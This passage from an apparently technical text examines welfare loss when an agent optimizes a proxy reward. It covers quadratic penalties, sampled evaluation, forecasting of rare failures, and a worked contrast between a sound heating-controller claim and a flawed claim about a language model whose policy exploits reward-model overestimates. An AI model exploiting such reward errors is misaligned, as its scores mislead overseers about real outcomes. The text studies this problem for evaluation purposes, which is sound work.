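A designer can also add curvature to the proxy by penalising departures from a familiar outcome. Whether this reduces the loss depends on which outcome the penalty favours. Spokoiny covers quadratic penalties, which increase curvature without changing the third derivative. In the flat direction above, an error with slope 1 moves the agent from the true optimum at 0 to x = 10, a loss of 5. With an added penalty of (x − 2)²/2, the agent stops at 2.7 and the loss falls to 0.37. If the familiar outcome were 20 instead of 2, the agent would stop at 19.1 and the loss would rise to 18.

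### Measuring welfare on sampled outcomes

An evaluator may be able to sample what the trained agent does and rate the results by true welfare, without using the theory. This tests the agent at x̂, including any error it has learned to exploit. The test can show whether the agent does better than an alternative, but it can't measure the welfare loss, which also depends on the unknown U(x*).

Rare, large errors are the main difficulty. If 1,000 independent samples contain no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If each failure reduces welfare by 100 units, the expected loss from failures could be 0.3 units per outcome, and it has no upper limit unless the loss from a single failure is limited. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of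 queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in such an evaluation but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of only counting failures. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate it to larger numbers of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and for one class of behaviour 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they warn that the test set may be too small to show the extreme tail. The forecast can help a developer decide where to look, but it isn't an upper bound.

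### The form of a defensible claim

Someone who reports a quadratic welfare loss should state the region, the measure of error, the constants and where they came from, the radius, the promised accuracy, and the unverified assumptions. The table lists these for two invented claims. One is about a controller that keeps an office at 21 degrees, with welfare measured in pounds per day. The other is about a language model trained on a learned reward, with all scores between 0 and 1.

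| Part of the claim | Office heating | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 16 to 26 degrees | Not stated |
| Measure of error | Slope of true welfare at 21 degrees, between 1.9 and 2.1 in size | Mean squared reward error of 0.0001 on 10,000 responses from the reference policy |
| Constants and their source | Curvature at 21 degrees between 3.8 and 4.2, from trials; third derivative at most 1 within 0.75 degrees, from an engineer's judgement | β = 0.05, from the training settings |
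| Radius | ĥ ≤ 3/8; here ĥ is at most 0.146 | Not stated |
| Promised accuracy | Loss between 0.39 and 0.63 | Loss "about 0.0001/(2β) = 0.001" |
| Unverified assumptions | The third-derivative bound; strong concavity from 16 to 26 degrees | Not stated |

The heating claim is sound. It allows for measurement error in the slope and curvature and for approximation error. A reader who doubts the engineer can redo the calculation. For example, if the third derivative could be as large as 2.5, the theorem would still apply, and the loss would lie between 0.35 and 0.69.

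The language-model claim uses an average error where the guarantee requires the range of the error. If all responses are equally good and the reward model overestimates one in 10,000 by 1, the sample can give exactly the reported mean squared error. But R is then 1/0.05 = 20, about 140 times the radius for 10 per cent accuracy, and the loss at the proxy's optimum is 0.46 instead of 0.001. Rating even ten responses from the fully trained policy would have exposed the error, because the reward model would have overestimated almost all of them.
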